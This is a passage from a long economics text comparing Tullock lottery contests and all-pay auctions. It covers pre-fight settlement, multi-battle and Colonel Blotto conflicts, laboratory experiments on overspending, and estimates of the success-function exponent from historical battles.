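The source of the head start also matters. Mountains and a good reputation with a judge may cost nothing now. But if b stands for fortifications that the two sides built earlier, at the same cost per unit as effort in the contest, then a peaceful border with b = 25 on each side cost them 50 in total, as much as the lottery contest without head starts.

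Yu also allows for draws by adding a constant z to the denominator, as Blavatskyy did. At r = 1, two equal rivals then spend nothing if z is at least V, but neither gets the prize, so peace leaves the disputed land unoccupied.

### Settling before the fight

Defenders of the two standard models can reply that the contest describes only what happens if talks fail. In *Theorizing about conflict*, Hirshleifer treats settlement as a separate choice that depends on the rivals' preferences, opportunities and perceptions. Ewerhart assumes that negotiations are impossible or have already failed, and lists reasons for failure that other researchers have studied, including private information, promises nobody can enforce, and leaders who gain from war while others bear the losses.

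On this view, the success function determines what each side can demand in the talks. Two equal claimants to land worth 100 to each expect a net gain of 25 from a lottery contest, so both do better under any division that gives each more than 25. Settling saves the 50 they would have spent in total. In an all-pay auction, each expects a net gain of zero from fighting, so a claimant does better by accepting even a tenth of the land, and settling saves an expected 100. For Tullock contests between these two cases, settling saves 50 × r until r reaches 2, and 100 after that.

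When the claimants value the land differently, settling can save them more in the lottery contest than in the auction. Suppose the stronger claimant, who values the land more, can keep it and pay the other to leave. If the land is worth 100 to one and 50 to the other, settling gains them 50 in total under either model, because their payoffs from fighting add up to 50 in both. If it is worth 100 and 25, settling gains them 35 in the lottery contest but only 25 in the auction, where the stronger claimant would usually have won anyway.

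A larger gain from settlement gives both sides more reason to agree, but it does not ensure that they will. In the all-pay auction between equals, both claimants prefer almost any division to fighting, so they can still disagree widely over which division to choose.

These figures assume that the claimants negotiate before they spend anything, and that neither needs an army to bargain. If they arm first and then divide the land according to their chances of winning, each claimant's share equals its p_i. Arming for the talks is then the same game as fighting, and they still spend 50 in the lottery contest and 100 on average in the auction.

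An armed settlement can still prevent destruction. Suppose a fight would ruin a fifth of the land, and the claimants agree to avoid it and split the land this saves equally. Each then receives 80 × p_i + 10 and pays for its own arms. In the lottery contest, each spends 20 on arms and is left with 30, compared with 20 from fighting. Together they save 20 units of land but spend 40 on weapons they never use.

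Disarming before the talks would save that money too, but each side would have to trust the other. Under either standard model, a claimant that secretly kept a single rifle could take all the land from an unarmed neighbour. Under the logistic function with k = 0.04, a secret army that cost 20 would raise its owner's chance of winning only from 50% to 69%. That gain is worth less than the army costs, so the two sides could disarm without inspectors.

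## Does the choice still matter when a conflict has many battles?

Suppose two equal sides fight over a prize that goes to the first to win two battles. If each battle is a lottery contest, the sides together spend about 64% of the prize's value on average. If each is an all-pay auction, they spend all of it. The figures for a single battle are 50% and 100%, so the extra battles narrow the gap between the models. If one side values the prize more than the other, spending in the lottery contest can equal or exceed spending in the all-pay auction.

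### Lottery battles in sequence

The prize is worth 1 to each side. The sides fight one battle at a time and see each result before choosing how much to spend on the next battle. Because past spending is lost, only future gains affect their choices, so working backwards from the last battle gives the equilibrium. *Primaries and the New Hampshire Effect* (Klumpp and Polborn, 2005) solves this example as a model of US presidential primaries.

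If each side has won once, the third battle is an ordinary lottery contest for the whole prize. Each side spends 1/4 and has an expected payoff of 1/4.

In the second battle, the leader gets 1 if it wins and a tied conflict worth 1/4 if it loses, so it has 3/4 at stake. The trailing side gets the tied conflict if it wins and nothing if it loses, so it has 1/4 at stake. By the formula for unequal rivals, the leader spends 9/64, the trailing side spends 3/64, and the leader wins three times out of four. At this point, the expected payoff is 43/64 for the leader and 1/64 for the trailing side.

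Winning the first battle is therefore worth 42/64 more than losing it. Each side spends a quarter of that, or 21/128. Together they spend 21/64 on the first battle and 12/64 on the second. If they reach the third, they spend 1/2 on it, but this happens only a quarter of the time, so it adds 8/64. Expected total spending is 41/64.

This is the same discouragement effect as in a contest between unequal rivals, but here an early result creates the inequality. The loser of the first battle still fights, but the winner takes the prize seven times out of eight.

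Adding more battles barely changes total spending. Klumpp and Polborn calculate that it levels off at about 63% of the prize, even in a best-of-99 conflict. In such a long conflict, the first battle accounts for about 56% of expected spending. In the fourth battle, a side that has lost the first three spends about 1/5000 as much as the leader. Total spending stays limited mainly because one side soon gets ahead and the two sides then spend little on the remaining battles.

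In the 1980 Republican primaries, George Bush and Ronald Reagan put about three-quarters of their campaign budgets into states that voted before the end of March, even though those states had less than a fifth of the delegates. The model predicts this kind of early spending, but a theory in which later voters follow early winners would also predict it.

### All-pay battles in sequence

Konrad and Kovenock (2006), in *Multi-battle contests*, replace the lottery battles with all-pay auctions. Suppose two equal sides fight a best-of-three conflict over a prize of 1. In a tied final battle, they spend 1 between them on average, so each expects a payoff of zero. The side that loses the first battle therefore has nothing to gain from drawing level and stops spending, and the leader wins the second battle without spending anything. Because the first battle decides the conflict, winning it is worth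 the full prize to each side, and together they spend 1 on it on average.

This result needs a rule for ties, since both sides spend nothing in the second battle. Konrad and Kovenock give a tied battle to the leader here, because their rule favors the side whose position after winning would be worth more. If a coin toss settled ties, the leader would want to spend the smallest possible positive amount, and no such amount exists when money is perfectly divisible. If spending were in cents, the leader could win for about a cent, so the tie rule makes little practical difference.

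### Slightly unequal sides

The same backward calculation works when the sides value the prize differently. The table gives expected total spending.

| Values of the prize | One lottery battle | One all-pay battle | Best of three, lottery | Best of three, all-pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 50 | 100 | 64.1 | 100 |
| 100 and 80 | 44.4 | 72 | 54.2 | 54.5 |
| 100 and 50 | 33.3 | 37.5 | 27.2 | 0 |

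When the two sides value winning at 100 and 80, expected total effort differs between the models by 27.6 for a single battle but by less than 1 for a best-of-three conflict. The stronger side is still more likely to win the best-of-three conflict with all-pay battles (72%) than with lottery battles (64%).

In the all-pay version, if the sides are tied going into the final battle, that battle is worth 20 to the stronger side and nothing to the weaker one. The stronger side therefore keeps fighting if it loses the first battle, while the weaker side gives up if it does. Because the weaker side expects this, it has only 60 at stake in the first battle, against the stronger side's 100.

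More battles increase the stronger side's advantage. If each side needs k wins, Konrad and Kovenock's formula gives the stronger side an expected payoff of k(v1 − v2), up to a maximum of v1. If v1 is 100, the stronger side wins without spending anything in a best-of-three conflict when v2 is 50, and in a best-of-nine conflict when v2 is 80. Full dissipation is therefore a fragile prediction for long all-pay conflicts, because it requires the sides to be exactly equal.

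Spending can also be ruinous in individual conflicts, even though average spending is lower. With values of 100 and 80, a best-of-three conflict reaches the third battle less than 4% of the time. When it does, each side can spend up to 60 on the first battle, 20 on the second and 80 on the third. The two sides' combined spending can therefore approach 320, compared with at most 160 in a single auction. Konrad and Kovenock suggest this as one explanation for wars that cost far more than the prize is worth.

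### What keeps the losing side in the fight

Victory without effort, which is hard to reconcile with real wars, depends on the assumption that battles are worth nothing in themselves. Suppose the main prize is worth 1 to each side and each battle also gives its winner something worth 0.1, such as a captured town. In an all-pay conflict, a side one battle behind then fights for 0.1 against a leader fighting for 1.1, and wins that battle about 5% of the time.

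In a longer conflict, a side that is two or more battles behind wins the next battle half the time. The result of that battle would not change what either side expects from the main prize, so both fight only for the battle's own prize of 0.1. Konrad and Kovenock note that organisers of sports such as Formula One attach rewards to single races, which helps keep a championship competitive after one driver has a large lead.

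The discouragement effect also depends on the same people spending on every battle. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Disclosure and Temporal Refinement in Multi-Battle Team Contests*, study teams that send a different member to each all-pay battle and always fight all the battles. Suppose two equally able teams fight three battles, and victory is worth 100 to each member of the winning team. Whichever team won the first battle, the second has an even chance of affecting the final result. Since neither fighter in the second battle has to spend anything on the third, both have 50 at stake, and the one whose team is behind spends as much on average as the opponent.

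Expected total spending in this example is 150, whether the teams fight the battles in sequence or all at once. It can exceed 100 because three people on each team value the victory. Chen and colleagues prove that neither the order of the battles nor the disclosure of earlier results affects expected total spending.

### An upper limit on spending

Many conflicts do not follow a best-of-three rule. In a tug-of-war, for example, a side wins once it is a certain number of battles ahead, so the fighting could in principle continue forever. In April 2026, Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, published a limit that covers both cases. Let L be the smallest number of battles that can decide the conflict. If each battle is a Tullock contest with r up to 1 and both sides value the prize at V, expected total spending is less than

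(1 − ((2 − r)/4)^L) × V

In a single battle between equals, each side's expected payoff is (2 − r)/4 of the prize. In a conflict with many battles, the two sides' combined expected payoff before a battle is at least this fraction of their combined expected payoff after it, whichever side wins. The combined payoff is V when the conflict ends. If the shortest possible conflict has L battles, the combined expected payoff at the start is therefore at least ((2 − r)/4)^L × V, and the sides' total expected spending is below V by at least that amount.

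At r = 1, the limit on spending is 75% of the prize for a single battle, 94% for a best-of-three conflict and 98% for a best-of-five. Equal sides spend 50%, 64% and 64%, so the limit is loose even for short conflicts. As conflicts get longer, it approaches the whole prize and becomes almost uninformative.

Deng and colleagues therefore prove a separate result for long conflicts. In best-of and tug-of-war conflicts, spending stays below the full prize by a fixed margin, no matter how many battles a side must win. Under both rules, a win followed by a loss leaves a side in the same position as a loss followed by a win, so an early victory keeps its value and the side that is behind becomes discouraged.

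If victory instead requires many wins in a row, a single loss wipes out the leader's progress. Total spending approaches the full prize as the required number of wins grows. The same is true of a long tug-of-war that sometimes resets to the start. Deng and colleagues compare this to markets where new technology wipes out an established firm's lead, as digital imaging did to Kodak's in film.

The theorem does not cover all-pay battles. At r = 2 the formula would give V, which is also what equal sides spend in the all-pay version of the best-of-three conflict.

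### Battles fought at the same time

If the sides must choose their spending on all the battles at once, neither can fall behind before committing its money. Klumpp and Polborn find that in three simultaneous lottery battles, equal sides each spend 1/8 of the prize on every battle. Their total spending is 75% of the prize, compared with 64% when the battles are fought in sequence. With five simultaneous battles they spend 94%, and with seven or more they spend the whole prize on average.

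With enough simultaneous battles, lottery contests start to behave like one large all-pay auction, because luck in individual battles largely averages out. A side that spends 10% more than its opponent on every battle has only a 52% chance of winning each one, but about a 93% chance of winning a majority of 1,001 battles.

*Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (Fan, Kuang and Lu, 2026) shows that when r is at most 1, each side divides its spending evenly across the battles in equilibrium. This holds even if one side has higher costs, and for many ways of dividing the prize according to the number of battles won. Returns to spending diminish in each battle, so against an opponent who spends evenly, a side that spends unevenly gains by moving money from its best-funded battle to its worst-funded one.

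Fan and colleagues show that a pure equilibrium exists for every such prize rule and cost difference if r is at most 1/2 with three or four battles, or at most 1/3 with five or six. Above those limits, a majority rule leaves no pure equilibrium if the sides' costs are unequal enough. The sides may then randomise their total spending while still dividing it evenly across the battles.

### Colonel Blotto with all-pay fronts

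In a Colonel Blotto game, each side divides a fixed budget of resources among several fronts, trying to maximise the total value of the fronts it wins. Unused resources are worth nothing, so the success function affects where the sides send their resources and who wins, but not how much they use in total.

Suppose two armies of 90 soldiers fight over three equally valuable fronts, and the larger force wins each front. An army that always sends 30 to each front loses two of them to an opponent that sends 45, 45 and 0. That division loses two fronts to an army that sends 50, 0 and 40. Paarporn and Marden (2026) note in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* that an opponent who can anticipate a fixed division can exploit it, so the armies have to randomise.

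In equilibrium, the number of soldiers on each front is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 60 (treating soldiers as divisible). An opponent who sends y soldiers to a front wins it with probability at most y/60. With 90 soldiers in total, the opponent wins at most 1.5 fronts on average, however it divides them.

The army cannot draw the three numbers independently, because they must add up to 90. It can instead draw a single number u between 0 and 60. If u is below 30, the army sends u, u + 30 and 60 − 2u soldiers to the three fronts. Otherwise it sends u, u − 30 and 120 − 2u. A draw of 10 gives 10, 40 and 40, while a draw of 50 gives 50, 20 and 20. Each front's number is uniformly distributed, and the total is always 90.

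*Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games* (Bichler and Ghosh, 2026) describes the corresponding equilibrium for unequal budgets. If one army is half the size of the other and there are four equal fronts, the smaller army leaves each front empty half of the time. Otherwise it draws the number of troops it sends from the same range as the larger army, and it wins a quarter of the fronts on average. These are the same probabilities as in a single all-pay auction between claimants who value the land at 100 and 50.

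This solution fails if one front is so valuable that the smaller army cannot match the largest force its opponent might send there. Émile Borel formulated the game in 1921, but the first efficient method of finding approximate equilibria for any two budgets and any set of front values came in November 2026, from Bichler and Ghosh. Restricting the armies to whole units is an unreliable simplification. In one two-front example, an equilibrium in whole units lets one side gain a twelfth of the total value by sending a fractional amount, however small the units are.

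### Colonel Blotto with Tullock fronts

Under the Tullock rule with r up to 1, the armies do not need to randomise. If both divide their budgets in proportion to the fronts' values, an extra soldier brings the same return on every front, so neither army gains by moving any. When the fronts are equally valuable, each army splits its budget evenly. An army half the size of its opponent wins a third of the total value at r = 1, compared with a quarter in the all-pay example. *The lottery Blotto game* (Osório, 2013) shows how to calculate the pure equilibria even when the two sides value the fronts differently.

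When r is high enough, an uneven split can beat an even one again. At r = 3, an army that sends 45, 45 and 0 against 30, 30 and 30 wins an average of 1.54 of the three fronts, slightly more than half.

Fixed budgets also remove the discouragement effect. In *The dynamics of majoritarian Blotto games*, Klumpp, Konrad and Solomon (2019) study sides that fight a sequence of battles and need to win a majority. For a large class of success functions, each side divides its budget evenly over the battles, whatever the earlier results. An army of 90 in a best-of-three conflict sends 30 soldiers to each battle it reaches, even after losing the first. The early defeat gives it no reason to hold soldiers back because they have no other use, whereas a candidate who can keep unspent campaign money has a reason to give up.

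## Which predictions hold up in laboratory experiments?

People in laboratory experiments usually spend more in a lottery contest than the equilibrium predicts. In an all-pay auction between two equal rivals, average spending is close to the prediction. The gap between the two models is therefore smaller in the laboratory than in theory. Predictions of spending levels become less accurate as the number of rivals grows.

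### The same contest under both rules

In April 1996, Potters and colleagues ran both contests with students in Amsterdam, 66 in the lottery contest and 50 in the auction. In each of 30 rounds, the computer paired participants at random and gave each of them 15 points, of which they could spend any whole number competing for a prize worth 13 points. The instructions included a table of expected earnings for every pair of outlays, so nobody had to calculate probabilities.

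When rivals can spend only whole points, the lottery contest has one equilibrium, in which each spends 3. In the auction, each is equally likely to spend any amount from 0 to 12, for an average of 6. The table compares these predictions with the results. Figures for the last ten rounds are in brackets.

| | Lottery contest, predicted | Lottery contest, observed | All-pay auction, predicted | All-pay auction, observed |
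|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average spending by each rival | 3 | 5.05 (4.50) | 6 | 5.96 (5.87) |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 3.30 (2.84) | 3.74 | 3.78 (3.89) |
| Average total spending | 6 | 10.10 (9.00) | 12 | 11.92 (11.74) |
| Dissipation rate | 46% | 78% (69%) | 92% | 92% (90%) |
| How often total spending exceeds the prize | never | 21% (13%) | 39% | 38% (35%) |

Potters and colleagues rejected the exact predictions for both the lottery contest and the auction. Average spending in the lottery contest was significantly above the predicted 3, although 3 was the most common choice and became more common over time. In the auction, participants did not spread their spending evenly as predicted, and a few spent 14 or 15 on a prize worth 13. With 1,500 outlays, however, the test for an even spread can detect small departures, and the average, median and standard deviation of spending in the auction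 were all very close to the prediction.

The predicted differences between the two rules held up better. In the last ten rounds, total spending was significantly lower in the lottery contest than in the all-pay auction. It also varied less and exceeded the prize less often, but the evidence for these two differences was weaker (p-values between 0.05 and 0.10), partly because there were only nine sessions. Sessions also differed a lot. In one of the five lottery sessions, total spending averaged 12.78 over all 30 rounds, more than in three of the four auction sessions.

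The all-pay auction's good fit is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems, because a confused participant who picks a number from 0 to 12 at random plays the equilibrium strategy exactly. In the lottery contest, the same participant would spend twice the predicted amount on average.

### Two earlier experiments

Millner and Pratt reported overspending in 1989, in contests with r = 1 and r = 3. Potters and colleagues object that participants could react to each other's spending within a time limit, whereas in the model they choose simultaneously. Millner and Pratt also compared their results for r = 3 with a pure-strategy equilibrium, but none exists when r is above 2. The correct benchmark is average spending of half the prize by each rival.

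Davis and Reilly (1998) compared the lottery contest and the auction with four rivals. As predicted, participants spent more in the auction, but they spent well above the equilibrium level under both rules. Potters and colleagues criticise this design too. The participants had limited cash, which changes the equilibrium, and an auction with more than two equal rivals has many equilibria. The experiment also had few sessions, and participants played more than one version of the game in each, so the order may have affected the results.

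The first two objections cannot explain the overspending in the auction, because expected total spending does not exceed the prize in any equilibrium, whether or not cash is limited. Studies differ on the effect of experience. Potters and colleagues found that experienced and inexperienced participants behaved much the same. In *All-pay auctions versus lotteries as provisional fixed-prize fundraising mechanisms*, Duffy and Matros (2021) found that overspending in the auctions fell with experience but did not disappear.

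### How common overspending is

*That's the ticket* (Chowdhury, Mukherjee and Turocy, 2019) lists the results of 37 papers on lottery contests. Average spending exceeded the equilibrium in 51 of the 53 treatments. The median overbidding rate, which is the percentage by which average spending exceeds the equilibrium, is 53%. The rates range from −34% to 256%, with the highest from a contest among five people. The rate is 12% for Millner and Pratt, 46% for Davis and Reilly, and 68% for Potters and colleagues.

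The same overbidding rate wastes more of the prize when there are more rivals. In equilibrium, n equal rivals together spend (n − 1)/n of the prize, so their average total exceeds the prize once the overbidding rate is above 1/(n − 1). That threshold is 100% for two rivals, 33% for four and 12.5% for nine. At the median overbidding rate, two rivals spend about three-quarters of the prize and four spend 115% of it.

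Lim, Matros and Turocy (2014) varied the number of contestants. The theory predicts that each person spends less as the group grows, from 25% of the prize with two contestants to about 10% with nine. Participants spent more than predicted, by 30% in groups of two, 59% in groups of four and 230% in groups of nine. These rates imply that participants spent an average of roughly a third of the prize each, whatever the size of the group, so nine people together spent almost three times what the prize was worth.

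### A value placed on winning, or mistakes?

One explanation for overspending is that people enjoy winning. If winning is worth w on top of the prize V, equilibrium spending is the same as for a prize of V + w. In the last ten lottery rounds in Amsterdam, participants spent 4.5 on average, which is the equilibrium for a prize of 18, so they would have to value winning itself at 5 points. With that same value, average spending in the auction should be 9, but participants spent 5.87.

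The results for different group sizes are also hard to explain this way. Equilibrium spending is proportional to V + w for any number of rivals, so a fixed w should produce the same overbidding rate in every group. In Lim and colleagues' experiment, the rate instead rose from 30% to 230% as groups got larger. The pleasure of winning might be greater in a lottery than in an auction, or greater against eight people than against one, but a theory that lets w vary in these ways can fit almost any result.

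Potters and colleagues favour mistakes as an explanation. A participant who chooses at random has more room to go above 3 than below it, so mistakes raise the average in the lottery contest. In the auction, mistakes above and below 6 cancel out. Participants' written comments afterwards suggested that some understood the strategy, some were confused and more or less guessed, and many adapted to the results of earlier rounds. Envy and spite fit the results less well because they should raise spending under both rules.

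However, mistakes would have to be very common to produce the observed averages. If some outlays were random choices from 0 to 12 and all the others were exactly 3, two-thirds of all outlays would have to be random, including half of the outlays in the last ten rounds.

Mistakes on this scale are easier to understand when they cost little. Against an opponent who spends 3, overspending by 2 lowered expected earnings by only 0.4 points, or two Dutch cents, while underspending by 2 cost three times as much. Participants near the best choice have little to gain from being more accurate, which economists call the flat payoff problem. Participants in the lottery contest overspent by two-thirds, yet they still earned 92% of what they would have earned in equilibrium.

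### The same lottery, explained as a raffle

Chowdhury, Mukherjee and Turocy tested how much participants' behavior depends on how the contest is explained. Groups of four competed for 160 pence in each of 30 rounds, and in equilibrium each participant would spend 30 pence per round. Half of the 192 participants received typical instructions, which gave the formula for the chance of winning and then compared spending to buying lottery tickets. After each round, their screen named the winner. The other half bought numbered tickets, and their screen also showed the winning number. The chances of winning and the payoffs were the same for both halves.

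Average spending was 51.7 with the typical instructions and 40.7 in the raffle, so the overbidding rate fell from 72% to 36%. Spending already differed in the first round (71.1 against 56.8), before anyone had seen a result, which suggests that the raffle was easier to understand. Neither the value participants placed on winning nor their attitude to risk can easily explain the difference, because both versions offered the same prize at the same odds.

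Participants in the raffle also learned faster. For each round, Chowdhury and colleagues calculated how much expected income each person lost by not making the best reply to the rest of the group, then took the group's median. Their estimates imply that this median loss would eventually settle at about 11 pence in the raffle and 19 pence with the typical instructions, so participants in both versions would keep making mistakes.

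Presenting the contest as a raffle eliminated about half of the overspending, but the four rivals together still spent slightly more than the prize on average. The results were nearly the same at a British university with a strong creative writing programme and at an American one known for engineering, so differences between student populations are unlikely to explain much of the variation across the 37 papers.

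### Removing chance and making mistakes expensive

In an earlier experiment, *Overbidding and overspreading in rent-seeking experiments*, Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Turocy (2014) varied how the prize was awarded and how much effort cost. Groups of four competed for a prize of 80. In half of the sessions one person won the whole prize by lottery, and in the other half the group divided it in proportion to effort. Each unit of effort cost 1 in some sessions. In others the cost per unit rose with effort, so that e units cost e²/30. The equilibrium effort was 15 in all four versions.

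| Version | Average effort | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery, constant cost | 26.2 | 24.1 |
| Divided prize, constant cost | 23.0 | 20.0 |
| Lottery, rising cost | 29.0 | 18.6 |
| Divided prize, rising cost | 17.7 | 8.6 |

Rising costs test the flat payoff explanation because they increase the loss from large mistakes. If the other three participants each choose 15, a participant who chooses 40 instead of 15 loses 7.4 with constant costs and 28.2 with rising costs. Rising costs brought average effort much closer to equilibrium when participants divided the prize, but did not significantly change average effort in the lottery.

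Rising costs discouraged very high effort in the lottery, but they also made low effort cheap. With constant costs, 8 of the 36 participants stayed out most of the time in the second half of the experiment. With rising costs, most people chose an effort between 20 and 30. Measured in money, overspending was worse with rising costs. The average cost of effort was 39.4 per person instead of the predicted 7.5, so the four rivals together spent almost twice the value of the prize.

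Dividing the prize removes chance, but it also removes the single winner and gives participants clearer feedback about what their effort earns. The experiment does not show which of these changes matters most. A taste for winning outright does not fully explain the excess effort, since effort was still 53% above equilibrium when the prize was divided and costs were constant. In that case, the difference from the lottery was not statistically significant.

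Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Turocy also fitted quantal response equilibrium, a model in which people make mistakes but make costly ones less often. They scored the fit from 0 (no better than random choice) to 1 (perfect). The score was 0.96 with a divided prize and rising costs, but 0.46 in the ordinary lottery contest. In the lottery with rising costs, the model wrongly predicted that the most common choice would be below 15. The model therefore explains behaviour much better when the prize is divided than when it is awarded by lottery.

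### Risk attitudes and misread probabilities

Risk aversion does not explain the overspending well. In most of the experiments that Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Turocy review, risk-averse participants spend less than others in lottery contests. Differences in risk attitude can therefore help explain why some people spend more than others, but risk aversion would usually lower average spending.

In 1991 Millner and Pratt argued that risk aversion could explain their participants' overspending. Potters and colleagues replied that this requires preferences of an unusual shape. Risk aversion should also have lowered total spending in the Amsterdam auction, but spending there was almost exactly at the risk-neutral level. When the prize is divided, risk attitudes do not affect the equilibrium, yet participants still overspent.

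People may also misjudge their chances of winning. Someone who overestimates how much an extra ticket helps will buy too many. Economists have adapted theories of distorted probabilities to contests, but according to Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Turocy, these theories cannot explain the overall pattern of high and widely varying spending. The raffle results suggest a simpler problem, that some participants do not understand how spending affects their chance of winning.

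### All-pay auctions with more bidders

With more than two rivals, spending in the all-pay auction does not reliably match the prediction. Mistakes could explain this. With eight equal rivals, each spends an eighth of the prize on average in equilibrium, but choosing at random between zero and the full prize would still average half the prize. Mistakes that cancel out between two rivals would therefore raise total spending in a larger group.

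Gneezy and Smorodinsky (2006) ran experiments on all-pay auctions. According to Duffy and Matros, participants overspent, but the seller's revenue was largely independent of the number of bidders. If each person had made mistakes of the same size, revenue should have risen with the number of bidders. The result also supports the theory's prediction that equal rivals spend the same total however many there are, although the total was higher than predicted.

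Lugovskyy and colleagues (2010) could eliminate the overspending only by giving participants a lot of experience, keeping the same people together and allowing negative bids, all at once. Negative bids let participants make mistakes below zero as well as above it, which again suggests that the lower limit on spending causes some of the overspending. But keeping the same people together also makes it easier for them to cooperate by spending less.

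Faravelli and Stanca (2014), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, found no significant overspending in auctions among four people. Each participant had 8 euros to compete for a prize of 16, so nobody could spend more than half of its value. The equilibrium average was 4 euros, the middle of the possible range. Spending in their lottery contest also matched the equilibrium, which was 3 euros.

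### When the money goes to a good cause

Charities use both rules to raise money, and in fundraising the auction often loses its advantage. Faravelli and Stanca ran a second version of each contest, in which they multiplied total spending by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four participants. Each euro spent therefore returned 37.5 cents to each participant, including the spender.

This makes spending cheaper, so predicted average spending rises from 3 to 4.8 euros in the lottery and from 4 to 6.4 in the auction. The theory predicts a wider gap between the two rules, but the gap narrowed because participants spent much less than predicted in the auction. Faravelli and Stanca conclude that fierce competition makes people care less about what the group gains. Mistakes could produce the same result, because the predicted average of 6.4 is close to the limit of 8, which leaves more room for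 errors below it than above it. The three versions that matched the theory had predictions closer to the middle of the range.

In some other fundraising experiments, the lottery did at least as well. Duffy and Matros cite Corazzini and colleagues (2010), who raised significantly more with a lottery than with an all-pay auction, and Orzen (2008), who found no significant difference. Schram and Onderstal (2009) raised more with the auction, but their participants had private values for the prize. In a field experiment, Onderstal and colleagues (2013) raised more with a lottery than with an auction, but raised the most by simply asking for donations.

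In Duffy and Matros's own experiment, contributions had to finance the prize. Each participant had 400 tokens, and the prize was 100. If a group spent less than 100 in total, everyone got their tokens back. Otherwise one person won the prize, and each token above 100 returned either 0.25 or 0.75 tokens to every member of the group. With such large endowments, nobody contributes in the auction's equilibrium. In three of the four treatments, the lottery also has an equilibrium in which total contributions exceed the prize. The table gives average spending per person.

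| Group size and return per token | Lottery, predicted | Lottery, observed | All-pay auction, predicted | All-pay auction, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 people, 0.25 | 0 to 75 | 59 | 0 | 68 |
| 2 people, 0.75 | 100 | 149 | 0 | 159 |
| 10 people, 0.25 | 12 | 87 | 0 | 87 |
| 10 people, 0.75 | 36 | 202 | 0 | 211 |

The rule for awarding the prize did not significantly affect the amount raised in any of the four treatments. A higher return per token raised spending under both rules. Participants contributed between 15% and 53% of their tokens, much like people in similar experiments with no prize. Many of them may therefore have been giving to the group instead of competing, in which case the contest rule would have little effect.

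### Spending in two stages

In *Feedback in Dynamic Contests*, Goel, Yan and Zeidel (2025) tested the prediction that what rivals learn about each other halfway through an auction does not affect average total spending. At New York University Abu Dhabi, 180 students played all-pay auctions in pairs for a prize of 20 dirhams. They spent money in two stages, and whoever spent more in total won. After the first stage, they learned either exactly how much their opponent had spent, whether it was more or less than their own spending, or whether it had reached a threshold of 5 or 10 dirhams.

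In equilibrium, total spending averages 20 dirhams under every feedback rule. In the experiment, it was 7% to 9% higher, a small but statistically significant excess, with no significant difference between the rules. As in Amsterdam, average spending by two equal rivals was close to the auction's prediction.

The theory predicted behavior in the second stage less accurately. If both rivals have already spent 5 dirhams, neither can recover the money, so each should act as though the contest were starting again. Participants instead quit less often when both sides had already spent more, which Goel and colleagues interpret as the sunk-cost fallacy, the tendency to continue because of past spending. Participants did quit more often when the first stage left a wide gap between them, as predicted, but when they knew the exact gap, its effect was only about a third as large as the theory predicted.

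### What survives

All-pay auctions produce more spending than lottery contests, as predicted, when equal rivals compete only for a prize. This prediction does not hold reliably in fundraising. With two rivals, average total spending in the auction is also close to the predicted 100% of the prize, at 92% in Amsterdam and 107% to 109% in Abu Dhabi. Spending in lottery contests usually does not match the predicted level. With four people, predicted total spending is 75% of the prize, but actual spending was 129% with typical instructions and 102% in the raffle. The prediction that each person spends less in a larger group also failed in Lim and colleagues' experiment.

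Some of the theory's most distinctive predictions have been tested much less. Most experiments with the Tullock function set r at 1, so they cannot show whether equal rivals' spending clusters near 60% and 14% of the prize at r = 3. The direct comparisons of the lottery contest and the auction, in Amsterdam and by Faravelli and Stanca, gave everyone the same value for the prize, so they do not test whether the lottery produces more spending when one rival values the prize at less than 41% of the other's value.

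## Which conflicts does each model suit?

Experimenters set r, but anyone who applies these models to a real conflict has to estimate or guess it. One set of estimates for battles puts r at about 0.7 in seventeenth-century Europe and about 3.4 in the Second World War. The all-pay auction's formulas give two rivals' average spending and payoffs when r is at least 2, which is true of the second estimate but not the first, so neither model suits war in general.

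### What battle records show

Both estimates come from Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, which asks whether the result of a battle depends on the ratio between the armies or on the gap between them. To compare the two, Hwang uses a function that contains both as special cases. Rival 1 wins with probability f(x_1)/(f(x_1) + f(x_2)), where

f(x) = exp(c × x^(1−ρ) / (1−ρ))

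At ρ = 0, this is the logistic function with k = c. As ρ approaches 1, it becomes the Tullock function with r = c.

The parameter ρ determines how much a side must add to keep its chances unchanged when its enemy grows. Suppose 20,000 soldiers face 10,000, and the smaller army receives another 1,000. The larger army then needs 1,000 more under the difference form, 2,000 more under the ratio form, and about 1,400 more at ρ = 0.5. ρ also determines how spending responds to the prize, V. In a pure equilibrium where two equal sides both spend, each spends (cV/4)^(1/ρ), so doubling the prize doubles spending in a Tullock contest but quadruples it at ρ = 0.5.

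Hwang's seventeenth-century estimates use 315 battles from a 1908 lexicon of wars and adjust for which armies fought and in which war. The estimate of ρ is 1.13, with a standard error of 0.22, which is consistent with the ratio form and far from the difference form. The observed results are about 300,000 times as probable under the fitted ratio form as under the fitted difference form. But the two forms predict the winners of individual battles about equally well, with the ratio form correct in 213 of the 315 battles and the difference form in 206.

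The Second World War data come from Trevor Dupuy, a retired US Army colonel who compiled statistics on historical battles. The data give only the ratio between the two sides' combat power, so they cannot be used to test the difference form. The table shows what the two estimates of r imply without the adjustments for particular armies.

| | Seventeenth-century Europe | Second World War |
|---|---|---|
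| Estimated r (standard error) | 0.70 (0.12) | 3.42 (0.68) |
| Chance of winning with twice the enemy's strength | 62% | 91% |
| Chance of winning with 10% more strength | 52% | 58% |
| Total spending by equal rivals on a prize of 100 | 35 | 100 |

The lottery contest, which most applied work uses, fits neither period well. The largest power ratio in the data is 7.54, the smallest is 1/7.54 and the median is exactly 1, which suggests that each engagement appears twice, once from each side. If so, the standard error of the second estimate should be about 40% larger, and r could plausibly be as low as 1.5.

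The data for the later period also use a broader measure of strength, combat power instead of the number of soldiers. A poor measure of strength pulls the estimated exponent towards zero, so part of the rise from 0.70 to 3.42 may come from better measurement rather than from more decisive warfare.

Dupuy's curves, which Hirshleifer used to argue for the difference form, also suggest a high r. Their peaks lie slightly away from equality, which Hirshleifer, following Dupuy, attributed to the German army's greater effectiveness. A Tullock function with r = 3.42 would shift the peak even if the armies were equally effective, because added strength has its largest effect when a side has 84% of its enemy's strength. Greater German effectiveness would put the peak below equality for the Germans and above it for the Allies, whereas the Tullock function would put it below equality for both.

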